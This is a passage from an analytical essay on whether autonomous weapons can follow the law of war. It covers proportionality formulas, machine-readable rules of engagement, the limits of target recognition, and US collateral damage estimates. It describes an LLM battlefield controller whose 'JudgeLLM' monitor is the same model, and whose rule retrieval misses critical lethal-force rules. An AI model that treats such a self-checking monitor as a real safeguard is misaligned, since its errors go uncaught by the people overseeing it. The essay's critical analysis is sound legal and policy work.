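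A small missile would kill the whole family if they were at home. The software estimates a 50 percent chance that they will be there tonight, so the expected number of deaths is 2. By noon tomorrow the chance falls to 25 percent and the expected deaths to 1, but many of the drones will have left for the front.

| Option | MA | IH | IH / MA | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb on the workshop tonight | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | Fails proportionality |
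| Small missile on the workshop tonight | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | Passes every test |
| Small missile on the workshop at noon | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | Fails minimisation |
| Small missile on a parts depot tonight | 8 | 3 | 0.38 | Fails choice of target and minimisation |

The system chooses the small missile tonight. Almost everything behind that choice came from outside the legal formulas:

| Input | Where it comes from |
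|---|---|
| An MA of at least 3 | **Human:** the commander |
| The four options | **Software guess**, based on intelligence |
| The garage is a drone workshop | **Sensor guess**, which the model takes as given |
| The family's chance of being at home | **Sensor guess**, plus a prediction |
| What the missile would do to the flat | **Software guess**, based on weapons data |
| The MA scores | **Human:** annotators, or a model trained on their scores |
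| Counting only deaths, and all deaths equally | **Human:** the designers |
| How close two MA scores must be to count as "about the same" | **Human:** the designers |
| p = 0.5 | **Human:** whoever sets the legal limit |
| The list of forbidden weapons | **Human:** lawyers, based on treaties |

Small changes to these inputs change the attack, even though the legal formulas stay the same. If the chance that the family is at home tonight is 90 percent, the expected deaths rise to 3.6 and the system waits until noon. It also waits if the annotators give the noon attack an MA of 5 instead of 3. If p is 0.2, no option passes and the army does not attack.

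The example also exposes an error in the formulas. The noon attack would probably kill fewer civilians, but it fails the minimisation test because its ratio of harm to advantage is worse. An option has to pass every test, so the system treats the noon attack as unlawful. However, Article 57 doesn't forbid a commander from giving up some military advantage to spare a family. The error is easy to find because anyone can read the formula. Investigators might need many test cases to notice the same preference in a neural network.

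The minimisation test also compares only the options on the list. If the family always visits relatives on Fridays but the software never proposes a Friday attack, the formula cannot choose one, whereas a good planner would look for other options. The model also leaves open the larger dispute over how anyone could justify a particular value of p.

### Rules of engagement that a machine can read

The two 2026 designs that describe their rules most fully focus on mission orders, which are usually more specific than the treaties. In one, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture that Blycha and colleagues propose, a planner writes the mission plan in the usual military format and attaches executable clauses to it. Each clause pairs a paragraph of the order with a rule that states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any required notice. A legal officer reviews the clauses in advance, and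 they take effect when an officer approves the plan, a step that military procedure already requires.

Before launch, the system copies some of the clauses to a dedicated chip in the drone. The chip tests each manoeuvre and blocks any that the clauses do not allow, even if the radio link fails. Without a link, the drone is authorised to act only within the limits in the plan. But an order cancelling the mission cannot reach the drone until the link returns. If staff learn ten minutes after launch that a school has moved into the target building, they may be unable to stop the attack. The commander can reduce this danger by authorising the mission for a shorter time or a smaller area.

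For especially serious engagements, the design can require approval on behalf of several officers, such as a commander and a lawyer. Separate control programs give these approvals by applying clauses written beforehand, so one compromised program cannot authorise force on its own. The approvals don't require anyone to look at the target again or carry out a legal review at the moment of attack.

Blycha and colleagues leave judgements of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer, although the software could inform those judgements. A simulation comparing the harm caused by AI agents with and without the architecture is under way but has no results yet.

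The other design has produced results in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* by Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026). A language model directs simulated drones and ground robots guarding a checkpoint with four gates. The system has 30 written rules: ten rules of engagement, ten on workflow and ten on what each machine can do. One forbids lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. Another bars operators' instructions from overriding the rules of engagement.

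When a command arrives, the software picks the three rules with the most similar wording and adds them to the prompt, along with each machine's position and status. The language model returns a list of actions, which a "JudgeLLM" checks before the machines carry them out. The judge is the same language model with different instructions, so it may well make the same mistakes.

Choosing rules by similar wording can miss critical ones. In the worked example, an unknown vehicle approaches the west gate, and the software retrieves the rules on inspecting vehicles, verifying identity and protecting restricted areas. It misses the rule on lethal force and the rule that limits the machines to observing and reporting if they suspect noncombatants are present, because a command about a vehicle shares few words with either. The designers could fix this by putting every critical rule into every prompt,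 since each is only a sentence long.

Solanki and colleagues gave ten commands to each of four small language models, which ran on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. "Hybrid" success was the judge's verdict, which could allow for minor variations, while "strict" success required every necessary action to happen exactly as specified, with no rule broken. Gemma-2B, the smallest model, succeeded every time on both measures and took an average of 4.17 seconds from command to completed mission. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 80 percent on the hybrid measure and 70 percent on the strict one. Qwen-2.5-7B did worst, with no hybrid successes in three of the five categories of command, including the one that tested obedience to the rules.

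The test had only ten commands, so one failure lowers the score by ten percentage points. For the hybrid score, each model also graded its own output, so the strict score is better evidence. Even the strict score mostly measured whether the right machine went to the right gate. None of the ten commands ordered an attack. The explicit test of a forbidden order was "Send all assets to the east gate immediately", which breaks a rule about keeping every gate covered. A perfect score is therefore little evidence of whether the system would refuse to fire on a car with a family inside.

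A safer arrangement is to let the language model propose an action and have an ordinary program check it against fixed rules. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes checkers that block a forbidden action before the model's output becomes a command to another system. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so on its own it obeys a rule only with some probability. Kekatos (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, proposes a checker for military agents that reports which clause each blocked action would have broken. This is essentially Arkin's layout, with a language model in place of the robot's control software.

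Some orders vary too much for such a checker to cover completely. Kekatos gives the example of turning an agent's obligations into a tasking that follows the rules on marking, routing, sharing and keeping information. Fixed rules can hardly cover every way of wording such a tasking.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Explicit rules give the same result for the same inputs, whichever officer is on duty, and they make decisions easier to trace. After the invented strike, an investigator could see that the large bomb failed because its ratio was 0.60 and the limit was 0.50. But if a neural network produced the MA score of 10, the investigator couldn't tell from the formula why the score was 10.

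Formal rules are most useful for hard limits. Nallur points out that a satisfied constraint gives mathematical certainty that the system will never reach a particular state. If a clause forbids releasing a weapon within 300 metres of any hospital on a no-strike list, no military advantage can outweigh it. A model that had merely learned to avoid hospitals might still strike near one if the target were valuable enough. But the certainty of a formal rule covers only what the software has recorded. If the list omits a hospital, or the drone's recorded position is wrong, the drone can satisfy the clause and still bomb the hospital.

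Programmers can reduce that risk by writing the rule so that missing information blocks an attack. "Do not fire if civilians are in the building" allows an attack when nobody has looked, while "Fire only if someone has checked the building in the past hour and found no civilians" does not. The second version will sometimes stop lawful attacks, and the check may be wrong.

Unforeseen situations are harder to handle. Nallur notes that designers must decide in advance which rules to include, and that even simple contradictions between rules can make a system's behaviour hard to guarantee. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, lists three difficulties for a machine following the laws of war: the rules are of different kinds, meanings vary, and applying the rules can require reasoning about the situation as a whole. The checkpoint rule on "hostile intent" has at least the problem of varying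 meaning. A car that speeds up towards a gate may contain an attacker or a frightened driver, and the rule doesn't specify which sensor readings would confirm hostile intent.

None of these designs defines "excessive". Arkin's table and the coefficient p replace it with values somebody has to choose, and Blycha and colleagues leave the judgment to the commander and the legal officer. The checkpoint rules avoid the question by limiting the machines to observing and reporting whenever they detect possible noncombatants. An army might accept that restriction at a checkpoint, but it would rule out nearly every attack in a city where the enemy builds drones underneath people's homes.

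## Can a machine tell a lawful target from a protected person?

Arkin's governor and the formulas of Zurek and colleagues both assume that every soldier, civilian and building already has the right label. A real system has to work out the labels from sensors and databases, and no sensor directly detects whether a target is lawful. An army instead treats a shape recorded by a camera, or a call recorded by a phone network, as a sign of some legal fact, for example that a man belongs to an armed group.

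Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, distinguishes "legally determinative" features, which make a target lawful, from proxy features, which tend to occur with them. Even a uniform is a proxy, because soldiers are lawful targets as members of the armed forces, whatever they are wearing.

The table sets out five recognition tasks, roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

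| Question | What a sensor or dataset can show | Legal fact it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Is that a tank? | Shape, heat, sound or radar echo | The object is military by nature |
| Is that person armed? | A rifle-shaped object in someone's hands | The person is a fighter, or is fighting now |
| Does he belong to the armed group? | Clothing, contacts, phone records, movements | Membership of a kind that makes him a lawful target |
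| Is she taking a direct part in hostilities? | Digging by a road, making a call, driving a lorry | Her act directly causes harm and serves one side |
| Has he surrendered, or is he too badly hurt to fight? | Raised hands, a white flag, blood, stillness | A clear intention to surrender, or inability to defend himself |

### Vehicles

A tank is a military objective by its nature, so recognising one settles most of the legal question. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that distinction is therefore fairly simple when regular armies fight to destroy each other's equipment. Wood accepts that some anti-tank weapons that search for the sound or vibration of heavy vehicles may also pick out tractors and diggers.

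Published accuracy scores for automatic target recognition can be close to perfect. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, 2026) reports 98 percent accuracy for a model that identifies detailed features of military vehicles in radar images from MSTAR, an American collection from the 1990s.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested what networks learn from that collection, using ten types of vehicle. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the narrow frame that remained. The network still identified 73.3 percent of the vehicles correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The training and test images shared the same surroundings, so the network could learn to recognize the ground around each vehicle instead of the vehicle itself.

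On a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types, a network scored 96.8 percent in the scenes it had trained on and 22.8 percent in new ones. Telling 40 types apart is harder than telling a tank from a tractor, so these figures don't show how many tractors a weapon would hit. Another of Shaya's results is more relevant. For most vehicle types, the training data included images from the angle used in the test, but for a few it didn't. The network was right only 9 percent of the time on those few, and mostly mistook them for types it had seen from that angle. A weapon trained on every enemy tank but on few local farm machines might make similar mistakes.

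Systems that use ordinary cameras have the same trouble with unfamiliar conditions. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran an existing image model on 289 pictures of vehicles cropped from three videos of the war in Ukraine. It classified 81 percent correctly in one video, 88 percent in another and 45 percent in the third. The researchers, at the Dutch defence research organisation TNO, wanted a model whose errors they could study, not the best possible one. But an army that had tested the model only on the first two videos would have badly overestimated its accuracy in conditions like those in the third.

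Engineers can partly fix such a weakness once they know about it. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues, another TNO team, trained a detector on pictures of military vehicles without camouflage. Its combined score for finding and naming vehicles was 86.6 out of 100 on similar pictures and 56.8 on pictures of camouflaged vehicles. Adding AI-generated pictures of camouflage to the training data raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9.

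Finding the weakness is harder, because people cannot tell from the numbers inside a network which cues it relies on. Around 2019 the legal researcher Hughes warned that deep learning, the method behind these networks, can produce software that appears to work when it does not. Hughes thought armies could lawfully use it to recognise targets only in very narrow circumstances, and advised against putting it in fully autonomous weapons unless engineers could make it explainable and able to understand context. Networks have improved greatly since then, but the blanked-out vehicles are a clear example of this danger.

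They also show that testers can expose a bad cue without explaining the whole network. But someone has to think of the right test, and Alblas and colleagues note that nobody can try every possible image. A buyer may not know what data the supplier used for training. The TNO team tried to speed up the search by having other AI models group the test images and describe what each group had in common. The descriptions overlapped on military images, and the researchers do not consider the method ready to replace human inspection.

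### Armed people and members of armed groups

Rifles are smaller than tanks and easier to confuse with other things. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports that no public model was robust enough to detect weapons in general on surveillance video. It describes a new model, trained partly on pictures of hand-held objects that resemble weapons to reduce false alarms.

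Even a perfect weapon detector would not settle whether a person is a lawful target. Wood points out that in failed states and civil wars civilians may need to carry arms, often the same kinds that fighters carry. A rifle shows that a person could fight, but that is also true of an armed civilian.

Membership is easier to see in a regular army. If both sides require uniforms for all their soldiers and no one else, Wolf thinks the chance of error can be small enough to ignore in practice. (Medics and chaplains are an exception, since they may wear uniforms but are still protected from attack.) Many armed groups have no uniform, so an army may combine weaker signs of membership. In one of Wolf's illustrations, a person with all ten features on a list has a 90 percent chance of being a fighter, and a person with nine has perhaps a 75 or 80 percent chance.

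Press reports about Lavender, an Israeli system, mention features such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and often changing address. People who have fled a bombed district also change address, and may lose their phones on the way. A feature that separated fighters from civilians before the fighting reached a city may not do so afterwards.

Lawyers also disagree about what the features should predict. The ICRC's 2009 guidance limits membership of an armed group, for targeting purposes, to people whose continuous function is to fight, while the United States takes a broader view. Before anyone trains a model, an army must decide whether its label "member" includes the group's cooks and clerks. Wolf treats that decision as the first stage at which the duty to verify applies.

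Wrong labels distort the testing as well as the training. Suppose testers have a list of 1,000 "members", of whom 100 are clerks whom the army may not lawfully attack. A classifier that flags everyone on the list gets a perfect score, while a better one that leaves out the clerks gets 90 percent. Later attacks may not correct the list either. A drone can photograph a wrecked tank, but after a strike on a man in his flat, perhaps nobody will ever find out whether he was a fighter. If the army records everyone it kills as a fighter, its next training set will contain the same mistakes.

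### Direct participation in hostilities

A civilian who belongs to no armed group can still lose protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, set out the ICRC's three tests, all of which an act must pass:

- **Harm:** the act is likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects.
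- **Direct causation:** the act causes the harm in one step, or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does so.
- **Link to the conflict:** the purpose of the act is to support one side or to harm another.

Planting a roadside bomb passes the causation test, but assembling or smuggling its parts does not. Acting as a lookout in an ambush passes even if the ambush would have succeeded without one. Transporting weapons normally fails, unless the delivery is an integral part of a specific military operation. A drone would film the same lorry and crates in either case. The two cases differ in the plan behind the journey, which intercepted messages might reveal but video probably would not.

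Wood agrees that lookouts, bomb-layers and people who direct mortar fire by phone can be hard to detect, and suggests that a cautious system would treat them all as civilians until it had conclusive evidence. Open violence seems easier to detect, because a system could check whether a person is armed and is pointing the weapon at friendly soldiers or at people the law protects. Wood considers both checks suitable for object recognition.

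That would catch many real attackers, but it can miss whether a person's actions are linked to the conflict. A shopkeeper who aims a rifle at looters may look like a gunman threatening civilians, though he is helping neither side. Soldiers could misread the scene too, but they could ask a neighbour or shout a question, which few weapons can do.

### Surrender and incapacity

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks on a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or whose wounds or sickness leave him unable to defend himself, provided he does nothing hostile and does not try to escape. Critics of autonomous weapons often say that recognising surrender requires reading minds. Wood replies that the law requires the person surrendering to make the intention clear by a recognised act, such as dropping his weapon and raising his hands. A machine needs to recognise the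 act, and Wood says some existing systems can already do so.

It is uncertain how reliably machines would recognise a surrender signal in battle. *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (2026) describes a small indoor drone that responds to hand gestures. Its gesture classifier scored 99.7, 91.0 or 78.3 percent, depending on the test protocol. In flight, one version reached 85.0 percent and another 65.1 percent. The comparison with surrender is loose. Like the drone's user, a surrendering soldier wants the machine to recognise the signal, but he may be far away, half hidden by smoke and unable to raise one arm.

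Incapacity is harder to recognise, because an unconscious person gives no signal. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) reports field tests, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which flying and walking robots assessed 20 casualties played by volunteers and manikins. The best version of the system got 53 percent of the medical signs right. It correctly judged the state of the eyes for eight of the 20, movement for eight and speech for seven. The walking robots could approach the casualties with cameras, radar and microphones, which a drone passing overhead could not do.

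*ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) reports a better figure, 85.7 percent, for a system that sorts people into six actions such as limping, collapsing and running. But the "casualties" were healthy cadets acting out injuries, and they wore chest sensors that transmitted their heart and breathing rates, which enemy soldiers will not supply.

Wood answers that the law protects those who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, and that this depends on what the attacker could reasonably know. Infantry clearing a trench must notice more than a pilot flying over it. Visible blood is not enough to establish protection, because a badly wounded soldier who keeps shooting remains a lawful target.

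All this is right, but an army cannot reduce its duties by buying worse sensors. The duty to verify in Article 57 includes checking whether any rule in the Protocol prohibits the attack, and one of those rules protects the wounded. A weak sensor is a poor excuse if the army could feasibly have used a weapon with better sensors or sent someone to look.

### One million adults

When fighters are rare, most of the people a classifier flags can be civilians, as in the district where only 100 of 10,000 adults were fighters. A larger, invented example shows how accurate a classifier would have to be to avoid this. A city has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 2 percent are fighters, and an army's classifier correctly identifies about 95 percent of the fighters and 95 percent of the civilians.

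| | Fighters | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the city | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Flagged as fighters | 19,000 | 49,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 931,000 |

The classifier flags 68,000 people, and 28 percent of them are fighters. If only 0.2 percent of the adults were fighters, fewer than 4 percent of the people flagged would be fighters.

Wolf uses the term "false-positive rate" for both the share of civilians the classifier wrongly flags, which is 5 percent, and the share of its flags that are wrong, which is 72 percent. A supplier could truthfully quote a false-positive rate of 5 percent to a commander who needs to know how often a flag is wrong.

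For 90 percent of the flags to be right while the system still finds 19,000 fighters, it could flag only about 2,100 civilians. Its error rate among civilians would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent, and the list would still include those 2,100 people, whom nobody may attack.

A second check can help a great deal if its errors are unrelated to the classifier's. Suppose such a check, also right 95 percent of the time on each group, examines all 68,000 flagged people. It would still flag 18,050 fighters and 2,450 civilians, so 88 percent of the remaining flags would be right. But if both tests use phone records, both are likely to flag a nurse whose calls resemble a fighter's, and the second test may add very little.

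Wolf therefore suggests that human operators check features the software has not used, such as whether the proposed target is male. If half the wrongly flagged civilians in the invented city were women and all the fighters were men, this check would remove 24,500 civilians from the list. Only 44 percent of the people left on it would be fighters.

### How certain must an attacker be?

An army can also raise the threshold for flagging someone. In another of Wolf's examples, people who show every feature on a list are fighters 99 percent of the time, but only half of all fighters show every feature. In the invented city, a rule that required a full match would flag 10,000 fighters and about 100 civilians. It would also miss the other 10,000 fighters, so a commander might want to relax it.

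Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage, from choosing the features to locating the target. He does not set an acceptable error rate, but says an army must first measure how often its system is wrong. It can then judge whether an improvement is feasible by weighing the civilians it would spare against military drawbacks such as delay and missed fighters. Halving the errors spares one civilian for every ten flags if two in ten are wrong, but one for every 200 if one in 100 is wrong. Wolf would therefore expect an army to accept more delay to improve the worse system.

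This is a sensible way to decide how much more checking to do, but it doesn't settle what to do about any remaining doubt. Article 50 makes no exception for cases where further checks are impractical, so an army that is still in doubt about a person must treat him as a civilian. If requiring a particular list of features would miss half the enemy's fighters, that may be a reason not to require it, but it isn't evidence that the next person on a longer list of people is a fighter.

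A confidence score of 80 percent, Vestner's illustrative figure, leaves too much doubt. Even 99 percent would not satisfy Article 57 if an analyst could have opened a live video feed and seen a child. A score tested in a district full of fighters will also be too high in a district with hardly any.

It is safer to use a score to block an attack than to authorise one. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) describes a workshop of 27 legal experts held by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Most, if not all, agreed that programmers might be able to encode "doubt", but that the code should be a fail-safe and not replace a person's evaluation. A low score would then stop the attack, while a high one would only send the case on for further checks. The United States and Britain read the rules as permitting more reliance on machines, as long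 as decisions still reflect human agency and people remain accountable.

Even when a list correctly names a fighter, the army must later establish that the person in its sights is the person on the list. Soldiers who meet an enemy in uniform classify and locate him at the same moment, but a system that picks names from a database separates these steps. Wolf notes that the army may identify the person through another proxy, such as a mobile phone. Suppose 90 percent of the names are fighters, and the named person is carrying the phone 90 percent of the time. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, only 81 percent of attacks would be aimed at the intended fighter. In the rest, the named person might not be a fighter, or someone else, such as his daughter, might be carrying the phone.

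### A limited weapon in a suitable place

Wood's main reply to critics is that distinction governs how people use weapons, not what weapons can do. A hand grenade cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, yet soldiers may lawfully throw one into an enemy bunker. On this view, a commander should consider what an autonomous weapon does reliably, what it does badly and who is likely to be in its path. A missile that homes on radar signals may be lawful to use over a battlefield but unlawful to use near a civilian airport.

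For example, the classifier from the invented city could be used, unchanged, on a stretch of front line with 10,000 people, 9,500 of them fighters. It would flag 9,025 fighters and 25 civilians, so 99.7 percent of its flags would be right. Commanders can also limit the weapon to a small area and a short time, which makes it easier to know who is there.

The weak point is knowing who is there. Some civilians stay in their homes when the front arrives, and others come back to feed animals or look for relatives. Each of the 500 civilians in this example faces the same 5 percent risk as those in the city. A commander with evidence that an area is empty is in a much better position than one who only assumes that everyone has left.

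Wood extends the argument to a hypothetical enemy headquarters in a city, where five to ten civilians work, mostly as cleaners and secretaries. He assumes that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small autonomous drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five of the civilians, because its software may mistake a broom for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that using the drone is lawful, and that choosing the bomb would be unlawful because it would kill more civilians.

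Many readers will feel that the drone strike is worse than the bombing, because the drone singles out a cleaner and shoots her. Wood replies that a machine cannot carry out an "attack" in the legal sense. The commander carries out the attack, and directs both weapons at the headquarters. The cleaners' deaths are then incidental harm, which the commander must minimise and keep proportionate.

That conclusion depends on what counts as the target. Bruun and colleagues report that experts disagree about the rule that an attack must be directed at a "specific military objective". Some think a class of targets, such as enemy tanks, is specific enough for an autonomous weapon, while others insist on one particular target. The disagreement hardly matters in Wood's example, because the headquarters is a particular target and the attacker could lawfully have destroyed all of it.

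### Populated areas

The headquarters argument does not apply to the surrounding streets. A commander who sends the same drone to look for armed men across a district cannot claim the district as the target, because most of it is civilian. Article 51(5) of the Protocol prohibits bombardment that treats separate military objectives in a city as a single one. When no building is the target, each person the drone selects must individually be a lawful target, and the presumption of civilian status applies to each.

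Wood concedes much of this. He thinks that where fighters wear no uniform and no fighting is going on, it will be practically impossible for either a machine or a human soldier to tell them from civilians. He argues that both should hold their fire until someone takes a direct part in hostilities. A weapon built on that principle could respond to a gunman who is shooting, although it would still need to handle the case of the shopkeeper. It could not lawfully attack people on a list just because their database records resemble those of fighters.

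Autonomous weapons have more scope for lawful use against vehicles than against people, even in a town. A weapon that recognises one model of tank could be lawful on a road where nothing civilian looks or sounds similar, if testers have tried it in comparable streets and the commander has separately addressed the danger to people nearby.

The database classifier can still help with the search. In the invented city, 28 percent of the flagged people are fighters, compared with 2 percent of all adults, so an analyst who starts with the flags will find fighters 14 times as often. If each case takes an hour, 34 analysts would need about a year to check all 68,000 flagged people. An army that attacks everyone on the list within a few weeks must either use many more analysts or skip most of the checking.

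## Can proportionality be calculated?

A commander who has found a lawful target must still decide whether attacking it would be proportionate. This involves forecasting the civilian harm, estimating the military advantage, and judging whether the harm would be excessive in relation to the advantage. Software already does much of the forecasting and can supply some of the facts needed to estimate the advantage. But a program could calculate the final judgement only if somebody gave it a numerical rate for weighing civilian lives against military gains, and the law does not provide one.

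### How American forces forecast civilian harm

Before a planned air or artillery strike, American analysts prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's public instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes the process in detail, but a classified version has since replaced it.

Analysts work through up to five levels and normally stop at the first "low" result. At level 1, they draw a danger zone around the target, with a radius large enough for almost any conventional weapon. If the zone contains nothing civilian, the estimate is low. Otherwise they try to shrink the zone at levels 2 to 4 by choosing a guided weapon, a particular warhead and fuze, or a bomb that explodes underground or inside the target. Even when the estimate is "low" at one of the first three levels, an unprotected person standing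 in the open at the edge of the zone can face a chance of serious injury just under 10 percent.

If a civilian building remains inside the zone, or if civilians also use the target itself, the analysts move to level 5 and estimate casualties for each building:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The number of people comes from a regional table with separate figures for day, night and special events. The casualty factor is 1 or 0.25, depending mainly on whether the building reaches into the inner half of the danger zone.

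Suppose a house next to a drone workshop has 3,000 square feet of floor, half of it inside the zone. The table lists eight people per 1,000 square feet at night and two by day (both figures are invented). If the house touches only the outer half of the zone, the night estimate is 1.5 × 8 × 0.25 = 3 casualties, and the day estimate is 0.75, which the analysts round up to 1. If a corner of the house reaches the inner half, the estimates rise to 12 and 3, even if the affected floor area is the same.

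The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn analysts never to present the result as a precise "casualty count". The instruction's definition of a casualty includes the injured, so the result is also not a forecast of deaths alone.

### What the cut-off value was for

Until 2018, staff compared this estimate with a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which leaders set for an operation or a type of target. If the estimate exceeded the value, the command had to refer the strike to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated the decision. With a value of 2, the strike next to the house would have carried the restriction "day attack only".

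The trade publication Defense Daily traces the practice of limiting expected civilian casualties to 7 October 2001, when an armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who headed the drone cell that day, recalls that a military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar were not civilians. Months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on limits in advance. Gersten says the main purpose was to answer lawyers and other "second guessers". The limit was 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the later campaign against Islamic State, it was typically zero for a low-level commander.

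Neither the estimate nor the cut-off value was the legal test, because the estimate did not include military advantage and the cut-off value only determined who could approve a strike. Four expected deaths would not have needed referral under a cut-off of 5, but they could still be excessive if the target was a single lorry. A cut-off of zero would have required referral for one expected death, even if the target was a headquarters. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, complained that the zero standard went far beyond what international law requires and gave Islamic State time to commit more atrocities.

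Referring decisions to a higher commander was not always much of a check either. Gersten says that whenever he woke the head of Central Command to ask for a value of 15, the commander told him to use his own judgment.

The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it dropped cut-off values in 2018 because it had found them neither effective nor useful. It kept the estimates, and in 2022 it launched a civilian-protection programme that called for mapping where civilians were in real time and analysing risks more deeply before an attack. Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025 and lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force.

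*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also cut key civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. US forces killed hundreds of civilians between the cuts and August 2026, and *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported that the reaction might lead to a partial restoration. Removing a fixed number leaves more to human judgement in principle, but that helps little if fewer people have the time and information to exercise it.

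### What the estimates leave out

The 2015 method does not account for passers-by whose presence is unpredictable, weapon malfunctions, or secondary explosions, such as from ammunition stored in the target. It does not apply to tank guns or most aircraft cannon. It also assumes the target has been correctly identified, although a footnote says that most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentification.

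Two of these gaps mattered in Mosul on 17 March 2017, when an American aircraft dropped a bomb of about 500 pounds on a building to kill two snipers. The Pentagon's investigation found that the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there. The investigating officer concluded that he would not have approved it if he had known. No refinement of the blast radius would have corrected that forecast. (The death toll alone does not make the strike unlawful.)

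Deaths that come later are harder to include. The method adds separate forecasts for floods and toxic plumes, but the casualty formula counts people inside the danger zone. A strike that damages a civilian power line can therefore be "5 low" if nothing else civilian is at risk, even if the line powers a city's water pumps. If 50,000 people depend on the pumps, and losing them raises each person's risk of dying by one in 10,000, the expected toll is five deaths, more than in many strikes on houses.

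The law covers more kinds of harm than the formula does. Chatham House (2018), a British policy institute, concludes that harm counts if the attack will cause it and the attacker could reasonably foresee it. It includes disease as a form of injury and sees no reason in principle to exclude mental harm. A cholera outbreak caused by water pumps stopping after an attack could therefore count. Software that models power and water networks might forecast such effects better than an officer with a map, but its forecasts would depend on guesses about generators and repair crews.

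Armies could improve the forecasts by comparing them with what happened. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it was generally impractical to measure how well one estimating tool reduced civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and pointed to differences between predicted and actual harm. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official, said the military did not check its forecasts against actual deaths, and recalled using old census figures for Iraq in 2003. Another Defense Daily article notes that recalibration could correct underestimates of deaths as well as overestimates, which block attacks unnecessarily.

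Engineers would need the same records of actual deaths to train and test a machine-learning model.

### Military advantage has no natural unit

Investigators can, at least in principle, count the dead after a strike, but they cannot observe the battle that would have followed if the drone workshop had survived. The military advantage of destroying it depends on how many drones it would have delivered, how quickly the enemy could rebuild it, and what the attacker plans to do next. That advantage may be far greater on the eve of an offensive than during a quiet month.

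Software could forecast a workshop's deliveries and how long it would take to rebuild. To compare the workshop with a bridge and an enemy general on a single scale, someone must also decide how much attacking each would contribute to the commander's aims.

Suppose a staff scores the advantage and expected harm of each strike, and its software uses the rule "the harm is excessive if it exceeds *k* times the advantage". Here *k* corresponds to the coefficient *p* in the model by Zurek and colleagues. Strike A has an advantage of 10 and an expected harm of 3. Strike B has an advantage of 4 and an expected harm of 1.

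| | Harm ÷ advantage | *k* = 0.35 | *k* = 0.28 | *k* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike A | 0.30 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Strike B | 0.25 | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Depending on *k*, the software approves both strikes, only B, or neither. No treaty or judgment states that *k* is 0.35 rather than 0.20.

The advantage scores cause a less obvious problem. Another staff might agree about every fact, and that A's target matters more than B's, but give B a 2 instead of a 4. B's ratio is then 0.50, so at *k* = 0.35 strike A passes and B fails. The rule works only if a score of 10 represents exactly two and a half times the advantage of a 4, and ranking targets from 1 to 10 does not establish that.

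The staff must assign values to harm too. In *Collateral kids*, Provost and Wijenayake argue that harm to a child must weigh more than harm to an adult. If the one person strike B would kill is a child, and the staff counts a child as two adults, B's ratio again rises to 0.50. The staff would also need weights for a lost leg, a burnt-down school and a polluted river.

### Three certain deaths, or a one-in-five chance of fifteen

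Even with agreed scores, the staff must decide how to treat uncertainty. Strike C will kill three civilians. Strike D has a 20 percent chance of killing 15 and will otherwise kill nobody. The average is three deaths in both cases (0.2 × 15 = 3 for Strike D), so the army should expect about 300 deaths from 100 strikes of either kind.

A rule that uses averages treats the two strikes alike. A rule that uses the most likely result would give D a harm of zero, because nobody dies four times out of five. A rule that uses the worst plausible result would give D a harm of 15 and, with an advantage of 10, reject it at every value of *k* in the table. The treaty refers to harm that "may be expected", and that wording does not clearly select any of these rules.

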